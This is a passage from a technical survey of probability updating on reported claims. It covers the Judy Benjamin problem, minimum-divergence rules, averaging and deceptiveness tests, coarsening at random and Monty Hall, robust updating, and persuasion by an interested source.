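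That includes v = 1, where Williams's argument seemed strongest. Grove and Halpern treat "the conditional probability is close to 1" and "the probability of the Red Second Company area is close to 0" as different messages. Using their model, McCutcheon calculates that the first leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2 and the second raises it to 2/3. Headquarters may give the Second Company area a tiny probability because it thinks Red territory as a whole is unlikely, and that possibility favors Blue. A conditional probability close to 1 doesn't suggest that Red territory is unlikely. The continuity argument therefore fails if Judy hears a report of the officer's beliefs and the officer never rules anything out completely.

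This result depends mainly on the independence assumption. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that a uniform prior over distributions depends on how one describes them. If Judy instead treats the probability of Red and the split within each territory as independent and uniform, her prior over headquarters' beliefs is quite different, but the probability of Blue still stays at 1/2. She gets a different answer only if she thinks a lopsided split in Red territory is evidence about the probability of Blue.

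A defender of the posterior-weighted rule can describe such a case. Suppose the map is divided into many small squares, and headquarters has ruled out some of them and considers the rest equally likely. If Judy thinks every set of remaining squares is equally likely, most sets contain about half the squares in each area. The reported three-to-one split makes that impossible in Red territory. Among the sets that fit the message, the most common kind contains about 61% of the squares in the Red headquarters area and 20% of those in the Second Company area. That is 41% of Red territory, compared with 50% of Blue, so Judy's probability of Blue rises to about 55%. As v approaches 1, this probability approaches 2/3. The model confirms the direction of the posterior-weighted answer but not its size. It is also artificial, because on a fine grid Judy would have been almost certain beforehand that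 the officer would say something close to 1/2.

McCutcheon considers Grove and Halpern's prior equally unrealistic. It makes headquarters about 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 26.7% and 26.8% as one below 0.1%. An officer with good evidence that the patrol is in Red territory would give Blue a probability in the lower range, and such evidence is not rare. McCutcheon also points out that an officer who says "I don't know whether or not you have strayed" has told Judy that Blue is still possible, which is already mildly good news if she thought headquarters might have ruled it out.

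To see how these effects combine, McCutcheon simulates a poker game. Four players, one for each area, start with $250 each and play for small random stakes. A player's share of the chips represents the probability that headquarters gives to that player's area, and a player who goes broke represents an area it has ruled out. More hands represent a better-informed officer. In games where the two Red players' chips are split three to one and the Blue players still have chips, the Blue players together hold an average of 52.7% of the chips when the simulation covers games of up to 75,000 hands, and 49.2% when it covers games of up to 250,000. When one of the Red players is broke, the figures are 66.4% and 65.3%.

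These last figures fall slightly short of 2/3 because of what McCutcheon calls regression to the mean. Someone who leaves a poker table when one of two players has 2% of the chips, and later hears only that both are still in the game, should give the player who was behind more than a 2% chance of winning. Similarly, the Red headquarters area is smaller than Blue territory and was easier to rule out, so the fact that it hasn't been ruled out is stronger evidence in its favor. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical answer, because no one can say how much evidence Judy should expect headquarters to have.

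### Assuming that the officer left nothing out

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the posterior-weighted answer on different grounds. On this account, Judy charitably assumes that the officer's report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to stay as uncertain as possible. According to Yu, Vasudevan's justification applies the method Skyrms used for the die, which conditions on the composition of a long sequence.

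Suppose 1,000 patrols each land in one of the four areas at random, and headquarters reports that exactly three quarters of those in Red territory are in the headquarters area. If nothing made that area more likely, the imbalance is a coincidence, which is more likely in a smaller group. A three-to-one split is about 68 times as likely among 468 patrols as among 500. Having only 468 patrols in Red territory is about 8 times less likely than having 500, but the first factor outweighs the second. Given the report, the most probable outcome is therefore that about 53% of the patrols are in Blue territory, which matches the posterior-weighted rule.

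The answer depends heavily on the assumption that nothing relevant is missing. Suppose the ground in Red territory slopes toward the headquarters area, so that three quarters of the Red patrols end up in that area. The slope then explains the imbalance, and about half of all the patrols should be in Blue territory. A receiver who thinks the officer would have mentioned such a slope has some reason to move toward 53%. But in a real war game the slope is a much better explanation than chance, since random landings would produce a three-to-one split among so many patrols less than once in 10^27 attempts.

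In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), McCutcheon replies by analyzing the example that led Vasudevan to this interpretation and adding another example that supports the prior-weighted rule. McCutcheon agrees that the posterior-weighted rule contains hidden assumptions, but gives a different account of them.

### Accuracy and interpretation

Eva and colleagues support the prior-weighted rule with an argument about accuracy. They want an agent to choose, among the posteriors that the claim allows, the one it expects to be most accurate given its prior beliefs. They measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which agents always expect their own probabilities to score better than any others. They also require agreement with Jeffrey's rule, which they secure by using an f-divergence. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, leads to squared straight-line distance and so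 conflicts with Jeffrey's rule. The logarithmic score leads to the prior-weighted divergence. Shun-ichi Amari showed that this is the only f-divergence that arises from a strictly proper score in this way.

The direction of the divergence is easy to get wrong here. In an earlier version of their paper, Eva and colleagues tried to justify the posterior-weighted answer instead. McCutcheon (2019) addressed problems in that version in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, and Eva and colleagues then corrected them.

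One objection is that the argument judges accuracy by beliefs that the source has just contradicted. This is a serious problem for the forecast about rain and snow, but less so for Judy, because the officer has contradicted only her even split of Red territory. That split enters the prior-weighted divergence through the constant L and does not affect her choice of r. Her choice does depend on her prior of 1/2 for each territory, which the officer has not disputed. The argument is weaker where it requires her to minimize expected inaccuracy over the literal claim set, because this assumes that the officer's words contain everything Judy has learned.

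Eva and colleagues recognize this and separate updating from interpretation. In their main example, a scientist called Lena learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental outcome much more probable than she had thought. Her confidence in the hypothesis should rise if she already expected that outcome, fall if she expected the opposite, and stay the same if she had no view. The prior-weighted rule alone leaves it the same in all three cases. They therefore have the agent add a condition before updating. The probability of the "if" clause must rise if the agent believes the outcome will occur, fall if the agent believes it will not, and otherwise stay the same.

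This strategy gives the direction of the change but not its size, so Lena still has to decide how much more confident to become. If she requires only that the probability of the hypothesis be *above* its old value, no distribution that meets the requirement is closest to her old one, as with the claim "more than 80%".

For Judy, the added condition is that the probability of Red stays at 1/2, and minimizing any f-divergence then gives (1/8, 3/8, 1/2). Eva and colleagues suggest that the officer's admission of not knowing where Judy is may express this condition. McCutcheon takes the same admission as evidence that headquarters has not ruled out Blue. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what else the officer might have said.

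### How the officer came by the figure

The officer could have reached 3/4 in several ways. Suppose headquarters began with the same probabilities as Judy and then learned one of three things:

| What headquarters learned | Red Second Company | Red Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of patrols lost in Red territory drift into its headquarters area | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| A lookout in the Red Second Company area, who would spot a patrol there two times in three, has seen no one | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
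| A lookout has heard a noise that is three times as likely if a patrol is in the Red headquarters area as if it is anywhere else | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

In each case the officer can truthfully say that if Judy is in Red territory, there is a 3/4 probability that she is in its headquarters area. But Judy should stay at 50% in the first case, move to 60% in the second and drop to 33% in the third. The posterior-weighted answer would be right if the officer were 14% more likely to send this message when Judy is in Blue territory than when she is in Red.

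If Judy has no idea which of these is closest to the truth, she could decline to adopt a single number. Huisman (2014) defends this option in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, arguing that the rational response to a message like hers is generally a family of distributions. If she has to name a figure, 1/2 seems reasonable, because the message could as easily come from evidence against Blue as from evidence for it. The two directions of the KL divergence give answers only three percentage points apart here, so even a rough guess about why the officer said 3/4 should matter more to her than which direction she uses.

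## Whether the rule is coherent across all the claims one might hear

Under the posterior-weighted rule, Judy Benjamin can predict that any figure except 1/2 will make her more confident of being in Blue territory. The receiver can detect this kind of fault only by comparing the updates that different claims would produce.

### The averaging test

A Bayesian's current probabilities are the average of the posteriors they might come to hold, weighted by the probability of each message. For the patient who knows how often the source would report "80%" in each state, that report has a probability of 0.46 and would raise the patient's probability of improvement from 50% to 78.3%. Any other report has a probability of 0.54 and would lower it to 25.9%. The average is 0.46 × 0.783 + 0.54 × 0.259 = 0.5, which is the prior. The average always equals the prior because the probability of a message times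 the probability of a state given that message is their joint probability, and summing the joint probabilities over all messages gives the prior probability of the state.

A receiver who minimizes a divergence does not start from a joint distribution, but can still ask whether the resulting posteriors fit one. Let q_m be the posterior after claim m. The rule passes the averaging test for a family of claims if there are non-negative weights λ(m), adding up to 1, such that

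μ(s) = Σ λ(m) q_m(s) for every state s,

with some weight on claims that change the receiver's beliefs. Without that last condition, a rule could pass by giving all the weight to claims that the prior already fits. Gaifman and Vasudevan say that weights of this kind "support" the rule.

The rule is coherent for claims about the probability of a single event. If the source announces a probability β for E, minimizing the divergence in either direction gives the posterior βμ(·|E) + (1 − β)μ(·|not E), where μ is the prior. This posterior is linear in β, so it averages to the prior whenever the receiver's expected value of β is μ(E).

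### Claims about an average

In 1971 Friedman and Shimony showed that the posterior-weighted rule can fail the test when the claim gives an expected value. They used a physical system with several energy states, but a spinner with outcomes 1, 2 and 3 shows the same thing. Suppose the outcomes seem equally likely and a source is about to announce their average. The rule multiplies each prior probability by exp(βx) and rescales, so the probability of a 2 is always the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. The geometric mean of two different numbers is below their arithmetic mean, so the probability of a 2 falls below 1/3 unless 1 and 3 stay equally likely. It is 26.8% if the announced average is 1.5 or 2.5. Averaged over the possible announcements, the probability of a 2 is therefore below 1/3 however they are weighted, unless the receiver is certain that the source will say 2.

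Friedman and Shimony's argument needed a state whose value equals the prior average, which an ordinary die does not have. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this assumption with a short proof. Divide each posterior probability by the prior probability of the same state. For a state with value x, the ratio is exp(βx)/Z. To pass the test, the average of these ratios over the possible claims must be exactly 1 at every value of x that the prior considers possible. But each ratio is a strictly convex function of x unless β = 0, so their average is strictly convex too, and a strictly convex function cannot take the same value at three different points. If the quantity has at least three possible values, the rule therefore passes only if all the weight is on the claim that matches the prior average. (Shimony assumed equal prior probabilities, but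 working with ratios extends the proof to any prior.)

The receiver cannot fix the problem by lowering the probability of a 2 in advance. If announcements of 1.5 and 2.5 are equally likely, the average posterior is about (0.366, 0.268, 0.366). Starting from that distribution, either announcement lowers the probability of a 2 again, to 0.219. These adjustments stop only when the receiver considers a 2 impossible.

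The prior-weighted rule fails for the same reason. Its ratio of posterior to prior, 1/(1 + β(x − c)), where c is the claimed average, is also strictly convex in x. For the spinner, the rule makes the probability of a 2 the harmonic mean of the other two probabilities, which is lower still.

| Posterior after a claimed average of 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-weighted KL | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
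| Prior-weighted KL | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 |
| Chi-squared | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

The chi-squared divergence does pass if the claimed average is not too extreme. The ratio of posterior to prior is linear in x, so the posteriors average to the prior whenever the receiver's expected value for the announced figure equals the prior average. For the spinner, this works only for announcements between 1⅓ and 2⅔, because outside that range the formula would make a probability negative.

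### Deceptive rules

The averaging test requires weights on the possible claims, and a receiver may reasonably say they have none. Gaifman and Vasudevan therefore look for a fault that can be detected without weights. They call a rule deceptive, for a given prior and family of claims, if there is an event whose probability falls after every claim that changes the receiver's beliefs. For the spinner, that event is landing on 2.

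They imagine a receiver, Ann, who knows that the figure is already written on a piece of paper. If she would pay to look at it, she thinks it might change her beliefs. She knows that any change would lower the probability of a 2, so 1/3 is already more than she really believes. If she would pay nothing, she must be sure that she would learn nothing new, and then she has no use for an updating rule. The same fault can cost her money. Suppose she pays 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the outcome is 2. If she then sees that the figure is 2.5, she will be willing to sell the ticket for 27 cents. She can never gain from this pair of trades, and she loses whenever seeing the figure changes her beliefs.

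The same problem arises with an ordinary die. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that, under a uniform prior, the probability of a smaller range of values with the same average as the full range always falls. For a die, {2, 3, 4, 5} is such a range, and a claimed average of 4.5 lowers its probability from 67% to 60%, because moving probability to the extreme faces is an efficient way to shift the average.

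Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1987 that the posterior-weighted rule is always deceptive for conditional-probability claims. Suppose the claim gives the probability of B if A is true. Making A less likely, as with Red territory in Judy's case, reduces the term q(A)K in the divergence. Changing the probability of A also adds to the divergence, and Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof compares the two effects. Lowering the probability of A by a small amount δ adds about δ²/(2μ(A)(1 − μ(A))) and removes δK. In Judy's case K is 0.131, so lowering the probability of Red territory by one percentage point adds 0.0002 and removes 0.0013. Whatever the prior, a small enough reduction lowers the total divergence. The proof also covers the chi-squared divergence.

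The prior-weighted rule leaves the probability of A at μ(A), as it did for Judy. After a claim of v, the probability of "A and B" is μ(A)v and that of "A and not B" is μ(A)(1 − v). Both are linear in v, so the posteriors average to the prior if the receiver expects v, on average, to equal the prior probability of B given A. For example, if Judy thinks the officer is equally likely to say 1/4 or 3/4, her possible posteriors for Red Second Company, Red Headquarters and Blue are (3/8, 1/8, 1/2) and (1/8, 3/8, 1/2). Their average is her prior, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

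This is an advantage of the prior-weighted rule, but it has limits. If the officer might also say exactly 0 or 1, and Judy conditions to rule out what that message excludes, her probability of Blue rises to 2/3 after those messages and never falls after any other, so the rule fails the test again. The prior-weighted rule also fails for averages. The chi-squared divergence passes for moderate averages but fails for conditional probabilities, and the posterior-weighted rule fails for both averages and conditional probabilities.

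Claims that set a lower or upper bound are a problem for all these divergences. Suppose the patient gives improvement a probability of 50%, and the source will say either that the chance is at least 60% or that it is at most 60%. The patient moves to 60% after the first message but stays at 50% after the second, because the prior already satisfies it. The patient's probability can therefore rise but never fall. A Bayesian whose probability rose on hearing "at least 60%" would have to lower it on hearing "at most 60%". The problem comes from Stationarity, so changing the direction of the divergence doesn't fix it.

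### How much worse is deceptiveness?

Every deceptive rule fails the averaging test, because posterior probabilities that never exceed the prior, and sometimes fall below it, cannot average to the prior. But a rule can fail the test without being deceptive. If the spinner's outcomes are numbered 1, 2 and 4 instead, the posterior-weighted rule still fails, since there are three values, but no event always loses probability. The probability of the middle outcome falls after most announcements but rises slightly, to 34.6%, if the announced average is 2. Gaifman and Vasudevan regard deceptiveness as considerably worse than failing the test, because a receiver can escape the test by declining to assign probabilities to claims, but could escape the charge of deceptiveness only by not thinking about their own rule at all.

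The difference between the two faults seems smaller than this suggests. Consider a bet on the renumbered spinner that wins $3 on a 2, loses $2 on a 1 and loses $1 on a 4. Its expected value is zero under the uniform prior. By the convexity argument, its expected value is negative after every announcement that changes the receiver's beliefs. For example, it is about −5 cents if the announced average is 2, and about −16 cents if the average is 3. Ann's reasoning about the piece of paper applies equally to this bet and to a single event, and it still requires no probabilities for the claims.

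It matters more whether the receiver knows which question the source will answer. The earlier theorem that almost any updating rule is Bayesian for some reporting process applies when the list of possible messages includes every event claim. With the original spinner, a receiver passes the averaging test if they expect the source to announce 1.5 and 2.5 equally often, but to say outright "the outcome is 2" about 9% of the time. This satisfies the test formally but is of little practical help, because the source would have to announce a 2 more often than a 1 or a 3, and nothing about the spinner suggests this. When a forecaster publishes the same kind of figure every week, the receiver knows the question, and the fault is a reason not to rely on the rule. The fault matters much less for a remark that nobody could have anticipated.

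### Jaynes: such probabilities are not well defined

Some early defenders denied that there was a problem. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, pointed out that "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution, and concluded that they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the first statement reports a discovery about the average, while the second reports ignorance. In any case, the objection was that the receiver could revise a probability only downward, which means it must have been too high to begin with. Friedman added that reading the claim as a range for the average does not help. If the range contains the prior average, the receiver's probabilities don't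 change. Otherwise the receiver adopts the nearer end of the range as the new average, so the probability of the middle value still never rises.

Jaynes replied that the probability of a claim about an expected value cannot be well defined until someone specifies the propositions and the sample space. A statement about an average is not an event in the space of single outcomes, so Bayes' theorem does not apply to it there. Friedman and Shimony had themselves suggested this solution.

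This is a fair answer to the averaging test, but not to the charge of deceptiveness, which requires only that the claim might change something. Gaifman and Vasudevan still think Jaynes's position is consistent, because on their reading he used maximum entropy to choose a first distribution when a problem states all the physical influences at work, not to revise existing beliefs. One then conditions on events until the evidence shows that an influence was left out, before discarding the distribution and starting again. Nobody ever believed the initial uniform distribution, so the probabilities it assigned cannot have been too high.

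Even so, choosing a first distribution in this way can have strange results. Gaifman and Vasudevan describe Abe, who has no opinion yet about a bag of cheap and expensive apples and pears. Abe is about to learn what share of the apples are expensive. Whatever the figure, maximum entropy will make an apple at most as likely as a pear on the next draw, so Abe can predict that he will prefer betting on pears before he learns anything about the bag. If he asks about the share of *pears* that are expensive instead, the preference reverses. Jaynes would answer that Abe needs background knowledge to say which figure matters. Jaynes had such knowledge about dice. Hollowing out the spots shifts the center of mass, which makes the probabilities of opposite faces differ in the proportions 1 to 3 to 5, so the average roll reflects a real physical influence. That defense works where such knowledge exists,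 but it gives up the use of the rule at issue here, in which a receiver with real prior beliefs revises them after hearing a claim.

### Skyrms: conditioning in a larger space

Another response accepts that the receiver should be nearly certain in advance of what the source will say. The physicist Arthur Hobson defended this conclusion for data that do not link one trial to another, and Shimony replied to him in a 1973 note. Suppose a die is described only as a cube with numbered faces. Its center of mass could be anywhere inside, and only a tiny fraction of the possible positions would make the long-run average exactly 3.5. Shimony objected that someone who claims to be ignorant about the die should not give all the other positions a probability of zero.

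In *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985), Skyrms replies by conditioning on the composition of a long sequence, as in the earlier die example. Conditioning always passes the averaging test. With two spins of a fair spinner, the possible averages 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Given these averages, the probability that the first spin was a 2 is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 0, and the weighted average is 1/3. But the answers match the posterior-weighted rule only for long sequences, in which a fair spinner is almost certain to average close to 2. On this reading, the rule is coherent because the receiver gives almost no probability to any claim that would change their beliefs much.

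That does not answer Shimony's objection when the spinner's tendencies are in question. The earlier alternative, a prior over the possible biases, passes the averaging test without such certainty. But, as *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out, the result need not match the observed average. If every bias of a coin seemed equally likely beforehand, then after eight heads in ten tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is 75%, not 80%.

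### Williamson: the fault lies with conditioning

Williamson (2011), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, argues that conditioning is at fault where it conflicts with Williamson's own rule, which is to choose, each time the evidence changes, the most evenly spread distribution that fits all the evidence. If the claim is not an event in the receiver's space, the receiver can condition on it only by making up a prior for it afterwards, and a suitable choice of prior will justify any posterior. For example, a doctor could justify going from 50% to 99% confidence that a patient has cancer on learning that the moon is not made of blue cheese.

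This is a good objection to inventing the reporting process after the fact, but it is weaker against a receiver who already had at least a rough idea of the process.

Conflicts can also arise when learning a claim should affect more than one's belief in that claim. In an example that Williamson takes from Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, someone knows that Peterson is either Swedish or Norwegian, gives Swedish a probability of 0.2, and then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. With the example's joint probabilities, conditioning raises the probability that Peterson is Swedish to 0.5, but 0.8 seems right. The joint probabilities did not reflect what the statistic would imply about Peterson if it were true. Williamson concedes that the conflict disappears if a Bayesian adopts a rule requiring beliefs to follow known frequencies, and objects only that this makes the view less subjective.

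An example from Seidenfeld favors conditioning more clearly. Someone knows that a die's expected score is 3.5 and then learns that the roll was even. Conditioning makes 2, 4 and 6 equally likely. Keeping the expected score at 3.5 gives them probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, respectively. Williamson says that conditioning must be wrong if the 3.5 still constrains the new beliefs. But the 3.5 described the die before anyone knew the roll was even, and there is no reason for beliefs about an even roll to keep that average.

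Williamson also attacks the main argument for conditioning, which Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. It shows that a bookmaker can arrange bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who announces a different updating rule in advance. Williamson replies that such arguments would also imply, absurdly, that a juror should never change her mind. Suppose the juror knows that the prosecution is too competent to present evidence that counts against its own case. Her probability of guilt can then stay the same or rise, but not fall. A bookmaker who buys a bet on guilt from her now, and sells it back after the evidence has raised the price, makes a guaranteed profit.

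In a comment on the post *Deconstructing Dynamic Dutch Books* (Williamson, 2012), Corey gives what looks like the right answer to the same argument. The juror already fails the averaging test. If she expects to end up at either 30% or 60%, with equal chances, her probability now should be 45%, and a weak prosecution case should lower it to 30%. Evidence that would look incriminating to a stranger can lower her probability of guilt if she expected stronger evidence. Williamson considers a similar reply in the 2011 paper and rejects it because the story stipulates that the evidence cannot lower the juror's probability. But a conditioning juror could satisfy that stipulation only if she were certain that her probability would not change. The bookmaker therefore profits from the juror's incoherence rather than from conditioning, and a receiver with a deceptive rule is in the same position as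 the juror.

*An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew 2009) derives conditioning without betting arguments, from the requirement that new beliefs have the smallest expected squared error, calculated from the old beliefs over the states that the evidence leaves open. This derivation covers learning that an event occurred. When the evidence gives new probabilities for the cells of a partition, the same requirement conflicts with Jeffrey's rule. Someone who defends conditioning on these grounds therefore has a reason to reject both versions of the minimum-divergence rule, even for a claim as simple as "80%".

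## Allowing for how and why the claim was made

Conditioning also gives wrong answers if the receiver conditions only on a message's content and ignores how the source came to send it. The Monty Hall problem is the best-known example. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat. This time the host opens door 3 and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

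"The car is not behind door 3" is an event, and conditioning on it gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. The minimum-divergence rule gives the same answer. But the contestant has also learned that the host chose door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had no other choice. If it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door, and opened door 3 with some probability h. The probability that the car is behind door 2 is therefore

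(1/3) / (1/3 + h/3) = 1/(1 + h).

If the host chooses at random when both doors hide goats, h is 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3. The answer of 1/2 is right only if h = 1, meaning that the host always opens door 3 when possible. For any h, switching is at least as good as staying.

### Coarsening at random

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities* (a different paper from Caticha and Giffin's of the same title), ask when a receiver can safely ignore the reporting process. Their standard is full conditioning, which means conditioning on the report itself. For messages of the form "the true state is in U", conditioning on U agrees with full conditioning if the source is equally likely to send the message in every state in U, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of all these states by the same number, which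 cancels when the receiver rescales them.

If a source satisfies coarsening at random for all its messages, it sends each message with the same probability in every state where that message is true. The source always sends exactly one message, so in every possible state the probabilities for the true messages must add up to 1. Let a be the probability for "not door 3" and b the probability for "not door 2". If the car is behind door 2, only the first message is true, so a = 1. If it is behind door 3, only the second is true, so b = 1. But if it is behind door 1, both messages are true and a + b must equal 1. The host therefore cannot satisfy the condition, and conditioning on the content alone is wrong for at least one of the two messages.

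Grünwald and Halpern show that the same problem arises for any source that uses two messages, unless they are never true together or always true together. Coarsening at random is guaranteed only when no two messages can both be true. With three messages, it can still hold in some special cases. Suppose the host may also open the contestant's own door, and picks at random between the two doors that hide goats. Each state now makes two of the three messages true, and the equations are solved by giving each message probability 1/2 in the states where it is true. If this host opens door 3, doors 1 and 2 really are equally likely to hide the car.

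The condition also holds if someone chooses the question without knowing the answer. A contestant who asks "Is the car behind door 3?" and hears a truthful "no" should give each of the other doors a probability of 1/2. To pick a random goat, the host can pick any door at random and pick again if it hides the car. More generally, the source picks a question at random and may discard the answer and start again, provided that the chance of discarding is the same in every state. Grünwald and Halpern prove that such procedures produce every case of coarsening at random and no other cases.

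This gives the receiver something practical to check. Statisticians face the same issue when patients drop out of drug trials. If dropping out is unrelated to how well the drug works for a patient, the remaining patients are representative of everyone in the trial. Grünwald and Halpern cite a medical study in which physicians judged that the drug affected dropouts very differently from patients who stayed.

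### Messages that give probabilities

The condition extends to Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the source gives a probability for each cell of a partition, and each cell has its stated probability on the occasions when the source makes that report. Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's rule then matches full conditioning if and only if, within each cell, the source is equally likely to make the report in every state. This likelihood may differ between cells. For the patient who hears "80%", this is the earlier requirement that the source be as likely to say it before a partial recovery as before a complete one.

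When all the possible reports concern the same partition, a suitable process always exists, however often the source makes each report. One can construct it by choosing a report, then a cell according to the probabilities in that report, and then a state within the cell from a distribution that does not depend on the report.

No such general result is available for the posterior-weighted rule when Jeffrey's rule does not apply. Grünwald and Halpern consider a source that announces the probabilities of two overlapping events. Suppose the events are rain in each of two towns, and the receiver initially gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The source can send one of two messages, "70% in each town" or "30% in each town". It sends the first with probability 0.9 if it will rain in both towns, 0.5 if in only one, and 0.1 if in neither. The announced figures are accurate, because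 after the first message each town has a 70% chance of rain. The table shows the receiver's probabilities after that message.

| | Both towns | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conditioning | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Posterior-weighted rule | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Prior-weighted rule | 0.514 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.114 |

The posterior-weighted rule keeps the towns independent, so after the first message it gives rain in both a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the second message arrives instead, the probabilities of "both" and "neither" are swapped. The probability of rain in only the first town falls from 0.25 to 0.21 whichever message arrives, so the rule fails the averaging test and no reporting process can produce both posteriors. A different process could produce the rule's answer after the first message, but the posterior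 after the second would then have to be (0.01, 0.29, 0.29, 0.41) instead of the rule's (0.09, 0.21, 0.21, 0.49).

Grünwald and Halpern prove this for any two such messages that the source might send, unless both are "Jeffrey-like". A message is Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its two figures already makes the other one true. In the earlier example of two towns with similar weather, setting the first town's chance of rain to 80% raised the second's to 68%, so a forecast of 80% and 68% would be Jeffrey-like, but one of 80% and 67% would not. A pair of figures chosen at random has zero probability of being Jeffrey-like. The 2002 conference version of the paper adds that with more than two possible messages, exact matches can occur, but only for exceptional combinations of message frequencies.

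Grünwald and Halpern conclude that ignoring the reporting process is likely to be highly misleading, but their theorem shows only that the answers almost never match exactly, not how far apart they are. In the rain example, someone planning a trip to one town can safely use the posterior-weighted rule, because both methods give that town a 70% chance of rain. For someone insuring against a day without rain in either town, the rule would give almost twice the true probability. The chi-squared divergence happens to match full conditioning here, but it would not do so for every accurate reporting process either.

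### Guarding against the worst reporting process

Full conditioning is often impractical. Grünwald and Halpern point out that there can be too many states even to list, since 100 people who are each either ill or healthy have 2^100 possible combinations. Dominiak and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu that extracting the likelihoods can be computationally intractable even for someone who understands how the source works.

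If the receiver knows which messages are possible but not how the source chooses among them, it can prepare for the worst case. *Robust probability updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) treats updating as a game. The source sees the true state and picks any true message from the list, trying to make the receiver's prediction as bad as possible. The receiver chooses in advance which probabilities to adopt after each message, to keep the worst expected loss low.

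Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the true state. In the Monty Hall problem, let the contestant give door 1 the same probability k after either message, and the other closed door 1 − k. The host's choice then has no effect on the loss, which averages

−(1/3) ln k − (2/3) ln(1 − k).

The expected loss is smallest at k = 1/3, where it is 0.637. No other strategy can guarantee a lower one, because if the host tosses a fair coin when both doors hide goats, 1/3 and 2/3 are the Bayesian posteriors, and no predictions do better on average against that host. The contestant can therefore justify the standard answer without knowing h. Conditioning only on the content always gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

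Van Ommen and colleagues also describe a fair die whose result the source reports as either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". Conditioning on "1 to 4" gives each of those faces a probability of 1/4. The robust answer gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. If the source always says "1 to 4" after a 3 or a 4, then 1/4 is correct for that message, but a 3 or a 4 is impossible after "3 to 6". Averaged over both messages, the loss is 1.330 for the robust answer and 1.386 for conditioning on the content, whatever the source does.

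In both examples, a state gets the same probability after every message that allows it. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition reverse coarsening at random, because it exchanges the roles of states and messages in the original condition. The best strategy for logarithmic loss is the one that meets this condition and whose probabilities come from some possible process. For some arrangements of messages, including Monty Hall's, the same probabilities are also best for many other measures of loss. For others, the best probabilities depend on the measure, so the receiver has to decide what kind of error matters.

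Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that sources rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. The guarantee still holds when they don't, but a receiver with some idea of a source's habits can do better. A receiver could also allow for all possible processes and conclude only that the probability of door 2 is between 1/2 and 1, which is enough to justify switching. The game covers only messages that a state is in some set, so it doesn't directly apply to claims like "80%".

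### A source that wants the receiver to act

A source with an interest in the receiver's decision is more common than one that only wants to confuse. In the standard example, from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially assigns guilt a probability of 0.3 and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

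A Bayesian judge convicts at most 60% of the time. Let λ be the total probability of the results that lead to conviction. The judge's probability of guilt is at least 0.5 after each of these results, so its average over all results is at least 0.5λ. That average must equal the prior, 0.3, so λ is at most 0.6. The prosecutor can reach this limit with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty.

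Now suppose the judge accepts claims in full and updates as little as possible. The prosecutor says, "The probability of guilt is at least 50%." When a claimed range excludes the prior, minimizing the divergence in either direction moves the judge to the nearer bound, which here is 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor can say this in every case and always secure a conviction, although 70% of the defendants are innocent. A Bayesian who knew that the prosecutor always said this would stay at 30%.

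The difference comes entirely from the prosecutor's freedom to make false claims. If the claim "at least 50%" has to be accurate, meaning that at least half the defendants it is applied to are guilty, the prosecutor can make it in at most 60% of cases. The limit for the trusting judge is then the same as for the Bayesian.

Honesty does not always protect the receiver, though. Suppose the duty officer wants Judy Benjamin to move, and she will move only if her probability of being in Blue territory is at least 65%. The officer runs a test that bears only on which Red area she would be in, and truthfully reports that her probability of being in the headquarters area, given that she is in Red territory, is either 99% or 1%. The posterior-weighted rule raises her probability of Blue from 50% to 65.4% in both cases, so she always moves. By the same calculation as for the judge, no source could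 make a Bayesian in her position move more than 0.5/0.65, or 77%, of the time. The prior-weighted rule keeps Blue at 50%, so this trick fails, but a source could instead exploit how the rule responds to averages.

### Receivers who know the process but update imperfectly

Recent work on persuasion mostly studies receivers who know how the source produces its messages but don't follow Bayes' rule. It shows how much a source can gain when receivers depart from conditioning. Researchers model some of these departures with a divergence, but they don't test the minimum-divergence rule on claims about probabilities.

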